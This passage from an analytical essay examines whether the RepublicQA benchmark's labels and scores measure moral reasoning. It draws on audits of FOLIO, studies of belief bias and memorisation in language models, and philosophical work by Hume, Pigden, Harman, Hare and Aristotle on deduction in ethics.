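The formulas-only version of HexLogicAgent gives better evidence about the content of the items, because the language model does the reasoning itself and a solver crash can't explain a drop in accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3.2 has only the formulas, it loses about two points on ProofWriter and ProverQA but more than forty on RepublicQA. The English therefore contains something that matters to the gold labels and is missing from the formulas. It could be content that the translation drops, such as the connection between just actions and just people, or wording that makes one answer plausible without entailing it. Lost content fits the result better, because the translation rules demonstrably drop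 a good deal, but the result doesn't rule out suggestive wording.

Step-by-step reasoning involves neither a solver nor a translation, and it helps DeepSeek-V3.2 on the other benchmarks, but it lowers the model's score on this one. Of all the results, this most favours the view that the annotators labelled items by what seemed right. If they did, a model's quick answer might well match the labels more often than a careful derivation would. Tree-of-Thought, Cumulative Reasoning and DetermLR, which also make the model reason at length, lower DeepSeek-V3.2's score as well. However, all three raise Qwen3-30B-A3B's score, and chain-of-thought prompting slightly helps both Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

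A model that reasons step by step can also get items wrong when the labels are right. Ni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on their cleaned version of FOLIO. It correctly answered 89 per cent of the True items and 84 per cent of the Uncertain ones, but only 44 per cent of the False ones. When the same model wrote code for a solver instead, it correctly answered 77 per cent of the False items. A similar weakness could explain part of DeepSeek-V3.2's loss on RepublicQA.

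Most of HexLogicAgent's errors on RepublicQA were Uncertain answers to items labelled True or False, which we would expect if the labels went beyond what the premises support. But such answers made up an even larger share of its errors on ProverQA (75.0 per cent), where a prover verified the labels. The system therefore seems to be overcautious in general, which weakens its RepublicQA errors as evidence against the labels.

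Bad labels alone could explain a score of 37.5 only if nearly all of the 125 True and False labels were unsupported. A smaller number of bad labels is much more plausible, because audits of other benchmarks have found some.

### Label errors in FOLIO

FOLIO is the natural comparison because people wrote its items and several groups have checked its validation set of about 200 items. Their estimates of the label error rate differ a good deal.

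*LINC* (2023), a paper about combining language models with theorem provers, excludes 22 of 204 items. In eight of these, 4 per cent of the 204, the label contradicts the item's own formulas, which the researchers confirmed with a prover and by hand. The others have unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of formulas. Ni and colleagues put the rate of probable label errors at 1.5 per cent. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues had two mathematically trained reviewers check the sentences, formulas and labels. They corrected 17 labels, or 8.4 per cent.

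The highest of these figures is probably the most reliable. Ni and colleagues had one language model diagnose faults in the formulas and another repair them until the prover's result matched the expected label. This is a sensible way to fix typing errors, but it can also change a correct formula until it supports a wrong label. Even after the repairs, 39 items remained unresolved.

Brunello and colleagues found many more errors in the formulas than in the labels. Of 275 formulas, 117 (42.5 per cent) were wrong. Most of these were grammatical but misrepresented the English, for instance by leaving out a condition. The reviewers found no errors in a comparison set of 213 formulas from a logic course, where instructors had already checked the answers with software, so the reviewers weren't marking formulas wrong indiscriminately.

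When Brunello and colleagues ran FOLIO's original formulas through a solver, the result differed from the label 18 per cent of the time, more than twice the share of labels they ended up correcting. So when a solver's result differs from a gold label, the formula is wrong more often than the label, which is a reason for caution about Logic-LM's score on RepublicQA.

A wrong formula can also produce a wrong label. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a mislabelled FOLIO item in which one formula makes every professional with a high win ratio a member of the "Big 3". That formula may have caused the label error. The paper lists six more items with similar problems.

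Some disagreements don't come from mistakes. Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8 per cent of the FOLIO sentences ambiguous, meaning that a careful translator could defend two formulas that aren't equivalent. In about 2 per cent of cases, the label follows only with background knowledge the text doesn't state. FOLIO is mostly about everyday facts. A benchmark about justice probably has more of both problems, since people disagree about what justice is and have strong views about what is just.

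If RepublicQA had an error rate like FOLIO's 8.4 per cent, about 17 of its 200 labels would be wrong, and a perfect reasoner would score only about 92 per cent. HexLogicAgent leads LogicAgent by four items on DeepSeek-V3.2, so the wrong labels could easily account for that lead if they happened to favour HexLogicAgent.

### How to check RepublicQA

The most direct test is for people trained in logic to relabel the items without seeing the gold labels. They would work from the English, so a bad translation couldn't affect the result. For each True or False, they would name the premises that entail it. For each Uncertain, they would describe two situations, one with the statement true and one with it false. AI4SS's repository keeps the whole benchmark in one data file, so the relabelling wouldn't be a large project. If 50 randomly chosen True and False labels all passed, we could be 95 per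 cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of such labels were unsupported.

RepublicQA also includes written explanations, which average about six steps. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) presents a method for checking this kind of material and applies it to P-FOLIO, which adds human-written proofs to FOLIO's items. A language model translated each step into first-order logic, and a solver tested whether the step followed from the premises the writer had cited. Only 202 of 386 proofs (52.3 per cent) passed completely.

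Of 230 steps that didn't follow from the cited premises, 191 failed only because the writers had cited too few premises. Those steps did follow once the solver could use all the premises in the item. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found 21 mistakes in human reasoning, 11 in translation and 7 in the dataset's own annotations. If the same check were run on RepublicQA, the interesting steps would be those that still fail with all the premises available, because some would contain a moral assumption that the annotators made without noticing. The method doesn't work for Uncertain items, which have no conclusion to prove.

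The low scores need a separate check. Ni and colleagues' test program records timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers. Running Logic-LM on RepublicQA with the same kind of record would show how many of its Uncertain answers came from completed solver runs. If hardly any did, the 37.5 per cent would be no evidence about the labels. If most did, someone could correct the formulas by hand and run the solver again. If the solver still couldn't prove a True or False label from the correct formulas, the premises would not support that label.

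## Do models answer from the premises or from what they already believe?

Even if every gold label in RepublicQA were correct, a model could give the right answer without using the premises. It might judge the statement by what it already believes about justice, or remember what Plato concluded. Take two arguments:

- Whatever makes a city richer is just. Enslaving a defeated people makes a city richer. Therefore, enslaving a defeated people is just.
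- Every just act benefits the city. Freeing captives benefits the city. Therefore, freeing captives is just.

The first argument is valid, although its conclusion is repugnant. The second has an agreeable conclusion but is invalid, because an act can benefit the city without being just. As entailment items, the correct label would be True for the first and Uncertain for the second. Someone who judged only the conclusions would answer False to the first and True to the second.

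Psychologists call this tendency belief bias. In experiments that Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published in 1983, people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Logic still made a difference, since people accepted only 10 per cent of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

### The same bias in language models

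Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on similar problems in 2022. Like people, the models reasoned better when the content supported the logical answer. This happened with syllogisms and with the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule.

Those models are now very old, but Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested Qwen2.5-32B, which has a RepublicQA score. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines. One of the valid ones, assuming canines exist, is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." The table gives the percentage of syllogisms that two models classified correctly, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

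| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but rejected about four in ten valid arguments with an implausible one. A benchmark's makers could therefore change the model's score by choosing different conclusions. At these rates, the model would recognise 96 per cent of valid arguments if nine in ten had plausible conclusions, but only 80 per cent if half did.

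Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers separately for the arguments a model called valid and those it called invalid, then took the difference between the two averages as a "validity direction". They computed a "plausibility direction" in the same way from statements the model called true or false. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to the model's internal numbers could also change whether it judged an argument valid.

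Some of this similarity may come from the method. A biased model is more likely to call plausible arguments valid, so the average for "valid" partly reflects plausibility. But the similarity was about as high when the models reasoned step by step and showed little bias, so the method probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Does training to reason remove it?

Qwen3-14B belongs to a family of models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. It was still biased when it answered directly, but almost unbiased when it reasoned first. This suggests that the training helps mainly when the model reasons before answering.

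*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) seems to point the other way. It tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and believability agree minus accuracy when they conflict. The bias was 28.0 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next and −7.9 for the ordinary version.

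However, this measure is flawed because half the syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted all nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. This means that 64 of the 82 items where logic and believability agree are invalid arguments, compared with only 20 of the 78 items where they conflict. A program that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points even though its answers didn't depend on belief.

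The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next answers "incorrect" far too often, since it accepts only 43 per cent of the valid arguments. This tendency alone would produce a difference of about 30 points, so the model's 28.0-point difference is not evidence of belief bias. The same tendency accounts for most of the study's largest difference, 46.9 points for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

The results for the best models are more informative, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't have much bias of either sort. Four models scored at least 97 per cent even when logic and believability conflicted, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.2 per cent. Strong models from 2025 therefore seem to have had almost no belief bias on short syllogisms, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. These results don't establish how models would do on longer arguments about contested subjects.

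Researchers have also tried to remove the bias by using something other than the language model to judge validity. A 2026 task at SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, measured both accuracy and the influence of content. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each syllogism into first-order logic and uses a theorem prover to check whether it is valid. The believability of the conclusion doesn't affect the prover's result, but the translation could still be biased, for instance if it added a seemingly obvious premise that the original syllogism didn't state.

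### Arguments about duty

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests inferences about obligation and permission, which are closer to RepublicQA's material than whether some dogs are cats. Some of the problems fit common sense, such as those about whether breakfast is obligatory. Others go against it, with premises like "It is not obligatory to care for your children," from which it follows that you are permitted not to care for them. A third set uses nonsense, such as "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet."

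GPT-4o got 94.0 per cent of the common-sense problems right, 87.3 per cent of the nonsense problems and 72.3 per cent of those that go against common sense. Compared with nonsense, content that goes against common sense lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and common-sense content raised it by almost 7.

The paper reports the opposite pattern for a smaller model, Phi-4, with 88.0 per cent on problems that go against common sense and 75.9 per cent on those that fit it. These two figures are almost certainly swapped. The other models' percentages imply 200 common-sense problems and 220 of each of the other types. No whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0 per cent, but 176 out of 200 does. Swapping the figures also makes Phi-4's results add up exactly to its published total. If so, all five models did worse on problems that go against common sense, by 5 to 22 points.

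Some of the mistakes may not be mistakes in logic. Given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o did not conclude that you "can choose to" do so, because it interpreted those words, as many people would, to mean that you don't have to. Ozeki and colleagues also count "You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie" as invalid, although it is valid in Standard Deontic Logic. A model that strictly followed that logic would lose points for accepting the inference.

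Step-by-step reasoning helped less on these problems than on the syllogisms about dogs. It raised GPT-4o's overall score from 84.2 to 85.3 per cent but lowered Phi-4's from 82.5 to 78.6. The effect of content was also less consistent on a separate set of two-premise arguments about duty. GPT-4o scored 83.1 per cent on common-sense arguments and 78.8 on the others, while Llama 3.1 8B did better on the arguments that go against common sense.

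Comparable experiments with political conclusions are hard to find. They would be useful because people disagree about politics much more than about caring for children, so which conclusions count as believable would depend on whose beliefs the model had learned.

### Remembering Plato

A model can also answer from memory instead of from the premises. Free translations of the *Republic*, study guides and lecture notes are widely available online, so language models' training data almost certainly includes the book and a great deal of commentary. In his conversation with Polemarchus, Socrates ends up rejecting harm to anyone. A model that recalls this might answer False to "It is sometimes just to harm people who do no injustice," even when the premises are the ones Polemarchus accepts at 334c–d, from which the statement follows.

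The wording of the questions may encourage models to answer from what they already believe. RepublicQA's questions take the form "Is the statement X correct?", and a reader could easily think they are about whether X is true, or whether Plato thought so.

Fables raise the same problem, because most are old and famous. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories, mostly Western and many by Aesop. A model reads each story and chooses its moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward. The wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head out of his mouth. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

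The four wrong options, or distractors, are meant to catch a model that hasn't followed the story:

- The moral of a different fable, with similar characters if possible.
- Another fable's moral, with words added that describe the characters in this one.
- A moral that GPT-4o wrote from the characters' traits alone.
- A moral that GPT-4o wrote after seeing only the first tenth of the story's sentences.

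Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.8 per cent and GPT-4o 84.0. Nearly every model's most common mistake was to choose the moral that fits only the beginning.

To test whether the models were just recognising famous stories, Marcuzzo and colleagues altered the fables. In one version, a volcano gives birth to a rat instead of a mountain giving birth to a mouse. Changing the characters this way lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 2 points. But anyone who knows the original would recognise the new version, so the small drop doesn't rule out the possibility that GPT-4o relied on memory.

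GPT-4o's score fell by about 8 points when the researchers added empty remarks such as "A fact is a fact" to the beginning and end, and put matching wrong morals among the options. All the changes together lowered it by 12. These results show that GPT-4o is easy to distract, but they provide little evidence about what it remembers. The researchers acknowledge that newly written stories would make a better test.

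They also replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o's score fell to 30.1 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 17.3 per cent. In another version, they asked whether each moral was true or false separately, which let them check whether a model's answers were consistent. When GPT-4o wrongly chose a moral over "none", it had called that moral false in 21 per cent of cases. The figure was 38 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Across all the fables, GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 15 per cent and Claude on about 31 per cent.

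Memory alone doesn't explain this very well, since a model that remembered the moral should have detected that it was missing from the options. The models seem to have picked the most plausible option, even if they didn't rate it as correct. The similar mistake on an entailment benchmark would be to answer True or False when the premises establish neither.

Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that a model's size matters more than its reasoning ability, but their figures only partly support this. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.0 per cent, while DeepSeek V3, which is the same size, scored 70.6. The reasoning model that did badly, o3-mini, scored 66.3 but is probably much smaller.

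### Small changes to familiar sentences

If a model responds to a text's familiar wording and not to its meaning, its answer should barely change when a small edit reverses that meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. They asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. Each person saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. The table gives average ratings for three of the scenarios.

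| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays debts before buying things for themselves | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Always pays debts before buying food for their children | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

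The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. After the rewording, people's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. People and models were both told that strange wording was not an error, so a model had no good reason to treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame".

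Part of the fall in correlation may be because people's average ratings for the reworded scenarios are closer together, and correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation to predict. Some of the new scenarios are also very odd, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". But this can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to feeding one's children last.

The experiment also can't show whether the models relied on memorized versions of the published scenarios or reacted to words like "debts" and "prisoners" while ignoring the rest. Either would be a problem for RepublicQA, because whether a repayment is just can depend on a single clause about the owner's state of mind. All four models are old, though, and a current one might well take the children into account.

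### Withholding the premises

A statement-only test checks whether a benchmark requires its premises by showing the model only the statement and the three possible labels. If the model still does much better than it would by always choosing the most common label, it must be using something other than inference from the premises.

In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on two large natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, giving it only the statements, without the premises. It got about 67 per cent of SNLI and 53 per cent of MNLI right, when guessing would get about a third. It could do this because of how annotators had written the items. When they needed a statement that contradicted a sentence, they often just put in a word such as "nobody" or "never", and the classifier learned to associate these words with the label "contradiction".

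The classifier had many thousands of labelled examples to learn such habits from, and RepublicQA is far too small for that. A large language model could still do well without the premises by using its knowledge of Plato or its moral beliefs. We couldn't tell from a high statement-only score on RepublicQA which of these the model used, but we would know that many of the items don't require deduction.

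### What this would do to a RepublicQA score

Belief bias and memory could raise or lower a RepublicQA score, depending on the labels. They raise it when the label agrees with what a decent person would think, or with what Plato concluded. The labels usually do agree in the examples that Zhang and colleagues print. LogicAgent answers False to "The just man turns out to be a thief" and "All who repay debts are just", and the paper presents both as successes. A model trained on a summary of Book I could give the same answers without seeing the premises. If the annotators sometimes labelled items by what seemed right, as some of the scores suggest, belief would help even more.

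A model that answered every item True or False from its own beliefs could score at most 62.5 per cent, because the other 37.5 per cent of the items are labelled Uncertain. The published scores for direct answers range from 68.5 to 74.0 per cent, so those models must have got some of the Uncertain items right, either by using the premises or by picking up clues in the wording.

The paper doesn't include a statement-only test or a check for memorised passages. The closest experiment is a version of LogicAgent that had only the formulas, which scored much lower than the full system. This might be partly because a passage from Plato is harder for a model to recognise as a list of formulas. But the formulas still contain words like Just and RepaysDebt, and they leave out information a model might legitimately need, so we can't use the drop to work out how much of the score came from memory. A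 statement-only run on all the items would take an afternoon.

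## Is drawing conclusions from moral premises a form of moral or political reasoning?

If a model answered every item correctly in a perfectly labeled version of RepublicQA, using only the premises, it would clearly have reasoned its way to conclusions about justice. Whether that counts as moral reasoning depends on how much of moral reasoning is deduction, which philosophers have long disputed. The *Republic* has a good test case a few pages in.

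### The borrowed weapon

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus says that the best thing about wealth is that a decent man can die without owing sacrifices to a god or money to a man. Socrates turns this into a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then describes somebody who borrows weapons from a friend (331c–d). The friend goes mad and demands them back. Socrates says it wouldn't be just to return them, "as everyone I presume would admit", or to tell the whole truth to someone in that state, and Cephalus immediately agrees.

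As McAleer explains, the refutation has a simple, valid form:

1. If justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received, then it is just to return the weapons.
2. It is not just to return the weapons.
3. So justice is not telling the truth and paying back what one has received.

The moral reasoning is in reaching premise 2. You have to notice that these particular borrowed things can kill people, that their owner can no longer be trusted with them, and that this matters more than the fact that they are his. The rule about debts doesn't help with any of this, though it wasn't a careless rule. Shorey explains in a note that banks were rare in antiquity, so returning a deposit was the standard example of just conduct. The owner's madness doesn't cancel the debt, since Socrates and Polemarchus agree soon after that the deposit is still due "in a sense".

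RepublicQA's version of the story includes the moral judgement among its premises: no action that enables harm to innocent people is just, and returning the weapon to an unstable owner enables such harm. A model only has to put the two together. Suppose we leave them out and keep the bare story:

- Callias borrowed a weapon from Simon.
- Simon has gone mad and is demanding it back.

The correct label for "It would be just to return the weapon" is now Uncertain, because nothing in the premises concerns justice. Socrates, Cephalus and almost everybody else would answer False, but a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong. If we add Cephalus's rule that returning what one has borrowed is always just, the label becomes True. If we add the premises about harm instead, it becomes False. So the label depends on which rule the writer supplies, and a model gets no credit for identifying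 the better rule.

Cephalus also had choices he didn't notice, and McAleer lists four possible replies to Socrates. Cephalus could give up the definition, insist that returning the weapons is just, deny that the definition has this consequence (perhaps because a madman's demand doesn't make a debt fall due), or ask why a definition of justice has to hold without exception. McAleer thinks changing one's mind about the weapons is less plausible than giving up the definition, because most of us are surer of particular moral judgements than of general principles. That seems right here, but the validity of Socrates' argument doesn't settle which belief to give up.

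### Can the facts supply the moral premise?

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that a fuller description of the facts could replace a moral premise. He complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what *is* the case, then suddenly start making statements about what *ought* to be, and never explain how they deduced the second kind from the first.

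Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, treats this as a general point about logic, that you can't get out of a valid argument what you haven't put in. "God commands that I do X" doesn't entail "I ought to do X" unless we add the moral principle that I ought to do what God commands. Likewise, "Returning the weapon will get somebody killed" doesn't entail that returning it is wrong.

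If Hume is right, the moral content of a valid item is in its premises before the model begins. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior tried to show that he was wrong. One of Prior's counterexamples is:

- The English drink a lot of tea.
- Therefore, either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

"The English drink a lot of tea" entails "Either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot," since "A or B" is true whenever A is. Pigden (2025), in a review of the philosopher Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the example as a dilemma. If the "either-or" sentence is a moral claim, we have derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, "The English don't drink a lot of tea," and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, a moral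 conclusion follows from non-moral premises.

Another of Prior's examples looks more like ordinary reasoning. "Undertakers are church officers" entails "If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent."

Pigden answers Prior's arguments by replacing their moral words with words about hedgehogs. If the English drink a lot of tea, it follows that either they drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. If undertakers are church officers, it follows that undertakers are hedgehogs if all church officers are. Both inferences are valid, but nobody would say that we had discovered something about hedgehogs. The moral words in Prior's conclusions are just as irrelevant to the validity of his arguments.

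Pigden then proves a general result for first-order logic. If a predicate appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other predicate of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid. Suppose a valid argument has "just" in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that replacing "just" with "blue" made it invalid. Then there would be a situation in which the premises were true and the new conclusion was false. We could reinterpret "just" to apply to exactly the things that are blue in that situation. The premises would still be true, because they don't contain "just", but the original conclusion would be false. The original argument would therefore be invalid, which contradicts the assumption that it was valid.

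The result applies directly to RepublicQA, because its translation rules make "just" a predicate. If an item's correct label is True or False and "just" appears only in the statement, replacing it with "blue" wouldn't change the label. The word can therefore affect such a label only if it also appears in the premises. So the claim that a valid item's moral content is already in its premises still holds despite Prior's examples, provided that we don't count moral words that can be replaced without changing the label.

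It is harder to defend when "ought" applies to whole sentences, as it does in deontic logic. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", then "Callias can't repay the loan" entails "It is not the case that Callias ought to repay the loan." Pigden avoids the problem by denying that deontic logic is really logic, which seems a large concession.

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell accepts the inference about Callias and limits Hume's claim to allow it. In the logic she uses, some possible situations count as ideal, and something ought to be the case if it is the case in all of them. She claims that factual premises entail a moral conclusion only if they guarantee that it would be true whichever situations we counted as ideal. The inference about Callias meets this condition. If he can't repay, he doesn't repay in any possible situation, including whichever ones we count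 as ideal.

This exception matters little for RepublicQA. A first-order item could use "ought implies can" only if the writer included it as a premise, and that premise would contain the moral word "ought".

 

Pigden points out that Hume's gap is not peculiar to morality. Russell proves, again with suitable exceptions, that particular claims don't entail universal ones and that claims about the past don't entail claims about the future. Nobody concludes from this that claims about the future aren't factual, so Hume's gap doesn't show that moral claims aren't factual either.

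Deduction from moral premises can still be moral reasoning despite the gap. The content of a theorem in geometry is already in the axioms, but proving it is still geometry. Better objections concern what a person should do with a conclusion after deriving it.

### What follows and what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic is not a theory of reasoning. Modus ponens is the principle that "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q". According to Harman (1984), the principle has no exceptions, but the corresponding rule for forming beliefs does. Someone who believes both premises should sometimes give up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion.

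In Plato's Republic, Polemarchus changes his definition of an enemy because the old one would make it just to wrong people who do no injustice. He objects that "the reasoning can't be right". The reasoning is valid, but he is right to reject the conclusion. An entailment item cannot record that one of its premises had to be given up.

Harman also worries about clutter. "Debts should be repaid" entails "Debts should be repaid or the moon is made of cheese" and endless other trivialities that nobody should bother to believe. A person who reasons well has to pick out the consequences that matter, but in a benchmark the item writer has already done this by choosing the statement.

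Harman accepts in *Change in View* that logic is relevant to belief, since the fact that something follows immediately from what you believe can be a reason to believe it. Reasoning also probably doesn't always involve changing one's beliefs. A lawyer who works out what follows from the other side's case is surely reasoning, even if she believes none of it. A model answering an entailment item is doing much the same thing. But the lawyer doesn't need any view about who is in the right to do this.

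### Adjusting principles and judgements

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how people should revise their moral beliefs. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, changing either when they conflict. The aim is to make them fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes how philosophers usually weigh principles against judgements about cases. Intuitive judgements have substantial but limited weight, so a philosopher can discard one if necessary. The simplicity and appeal of the principles also count. Cephalus gives up a principle because of a case, but someone who thought eating meat was fine might change that judgement because of a principle. Two careful people can also end up with different combinations of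 principles and judgements.

Seeing that Cephalus's definition conflicts with his judgement about the weapons requires logic, but logic doesn't determine which of the two he should keep. That question never comes up in an entailment item, because the premises are fixed.

Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, though the essay gives only his own views. He argues that AI systems will often have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations, and that people do this through philosophy of this kind. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. An entailment benchmark would be poor evidence of either the capability or the disposition, because a model doesn't have to extend a concept if a premise already establishes how it applies to a new case.

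### Aristotle on precision and practical wisdom

Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns that we should expect only as much precision as a subject allows. Wealth and courage are good, but both have ruined people, so general claims about them are true only for the most part. McAleer contrasts this with Kant, who thought that moral principles must hold universally, and places Plato closer to Kant.

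If Aristotle is right, we can't repair Cephalus's rule that we should return what we borrow just by adding "unless the owner is mad". The owner of a borrowed weapon might be sane but furious with his brother, or the owner might be mad and the borrowed item a blanket. Logicians have formal ways to handle exceptions, but somebody still has to decide which consideration matters more in each new case.

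Aristotle gives this task to practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. In Book VI, he observes that young people can become excellent at geometry but don't seem to become practically wise, because wisdom concerns particular situations and takes experience. He adds that someone who knows only that chicken is good for you is more likely to produce health than someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but not which meats are light. RepublicQA's weapon item includes the premise that returning the weapon enables harm, which is like telling the model which meats are light.

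For Aristotle, practical wisdom can involve deduction. His examples of practical reasoning often combine a general premise with a particular one, and he thinks a wise person needs both kinds of knowledge. His point about the young geometers is only that people can become skilled with general knowledge without gaining knowledge of particulars.

### Hare's debtors

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave logic a much larger role. He thought we reason morally by working out what our principles imply and seeing whether we can still accept them. His argument relies on two claims about the word "ought". A person who sincerely accepts "I ought to do this" is committed to doing it. A person who judges that somebody ought to do something is also committed to the same judgement about anyone in a relevantly similar situation.

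Hare's main example, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), happens to be about debt. Suppose that Simon owes money to Callias, and Callias owes money to Nicias. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. Callias is tempted to say that he ought to do this to Simon, and Hare's argument then runs:

1. I ought to have Simon imprisoned, because he owes me money and won't pay.
2. So anyone in my position ought to have his debtor imprisoned.
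3. Nicias is in that position, and I am his debtor.
4. So Nicias ought to have me imprisoned.
5. So let Nicias have me imprisoned.

Callias can't accept step 5, so he has to withdraw step 1. This is recognisably moral thinking, because he has discovered by drawing conclusions that he can't recommend for Simon what he would refuse for himself.

Hare compared testing moral principles by their consequences to the way scientists test a hypothesis by deducing predictions from it. Socrates tests the views of Cephalus and Polemarchus in a similar way. Someone who was bad at deduction would miss the consequences of his principles and might keep terrible ones. Checking for consistency is also morally useful in its own right. If Callias believes that every debtor should go to prison, that he is a debtor and that he shouldn't go to prison, we can tell that he is wrong about something before we have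 any view on prisons.

Hare admitted that logic can't do all of this alone. Callias needs to know the facts and to imagine being in Simon's place, and the argument depends on his not wanting to go to prison. He can also avoid the argument by having Simon locked up without making any moral claim. A fanatic who cared enough about punishing debtors might accept step 5. Hare discussed a more extreme fanatic, a Nazi who sincerely accepts that he too should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish, and conceded that logic doesn't refute him.

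Deciding which situations are relevantly similar is also difficult. Callias might say his case is different because he fell into debt through bad luck and Simon through gambling. Whether that difference matters is a moral question, and someone has to answer it before the argument can begin.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Harman accepts that implications can be reasons for belief, and reflective equilibrium depends on logic to find conflicts. Hare accepts that Callias would learn nothing from the argument without imagination and some concern about what happens to him. Deduction is plausibly part of moral reasoning, as calculating a dose is part of medicine. A doctor who can't calculate doses is dangerous, but someone could pass an arithmetic test about doses without knowing what any of the drugs were for, so it wouldn't test their knowledge of medicine.

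An entailment item could include steps 1 to 3 of Hare's argument as premises and step 4 as the statement, which would be labeled True. The item would not include Callias's decision to withdraw step 1.

### The ship of state

RepublicQA also contains a lot of political material. Zhang and colleagues count 846 occurrences of "state", and their topic analysis identifies a group of political topics that includes tyrants, the distribution of wealth and the responsibilities of rulers. Yet they list political theory among the fields they might extend the benchmark to.

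In Book VI of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that philosophers should rule. Adeimantus replies that people who listen to Socrates feel like weak players of a board game whom an expert has gradually boxed in. They can't fault any single step, but they don't believe the conclusion, because they can see that most people who stay in philosophy become very odd and that even the best of them are useless to their cities.

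Socrates agrees that the best philosophers are useless, and explains why with a story about a ship (Plato, 488a–489a). The owner is bigger and stronger than everyone else on board, but he is a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the owner or get him drunk, help themselves to the stores, and praise whoever is best at getting control as a true seaman. A real navigator has to study the seasons, stars and winds, so they call him a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians and the navigator for the philosopher.

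This works well as an answer to Adeimantus, who treated the philosophers' uselessness as evidence against them. One possible counterexample is enough to answer him, and the ship provides one in which somebody has exactly the knowledge everyone needs and is useless only because nobody will listen.

"The navigator should steer the ship" and "A city is like a ship" don't entail "The philosopher should rule the city", because things that are alike in some ways differ in others, so the correct label would be Uncertain. We could make the argument valid by adding that whoever has the relevant knowledge should be in charge, in cities as on ships, and that philosophers have that knowledge about cities. But anyone who doubts the analogy will doubt these premises too, so the valid version is no more convincing.

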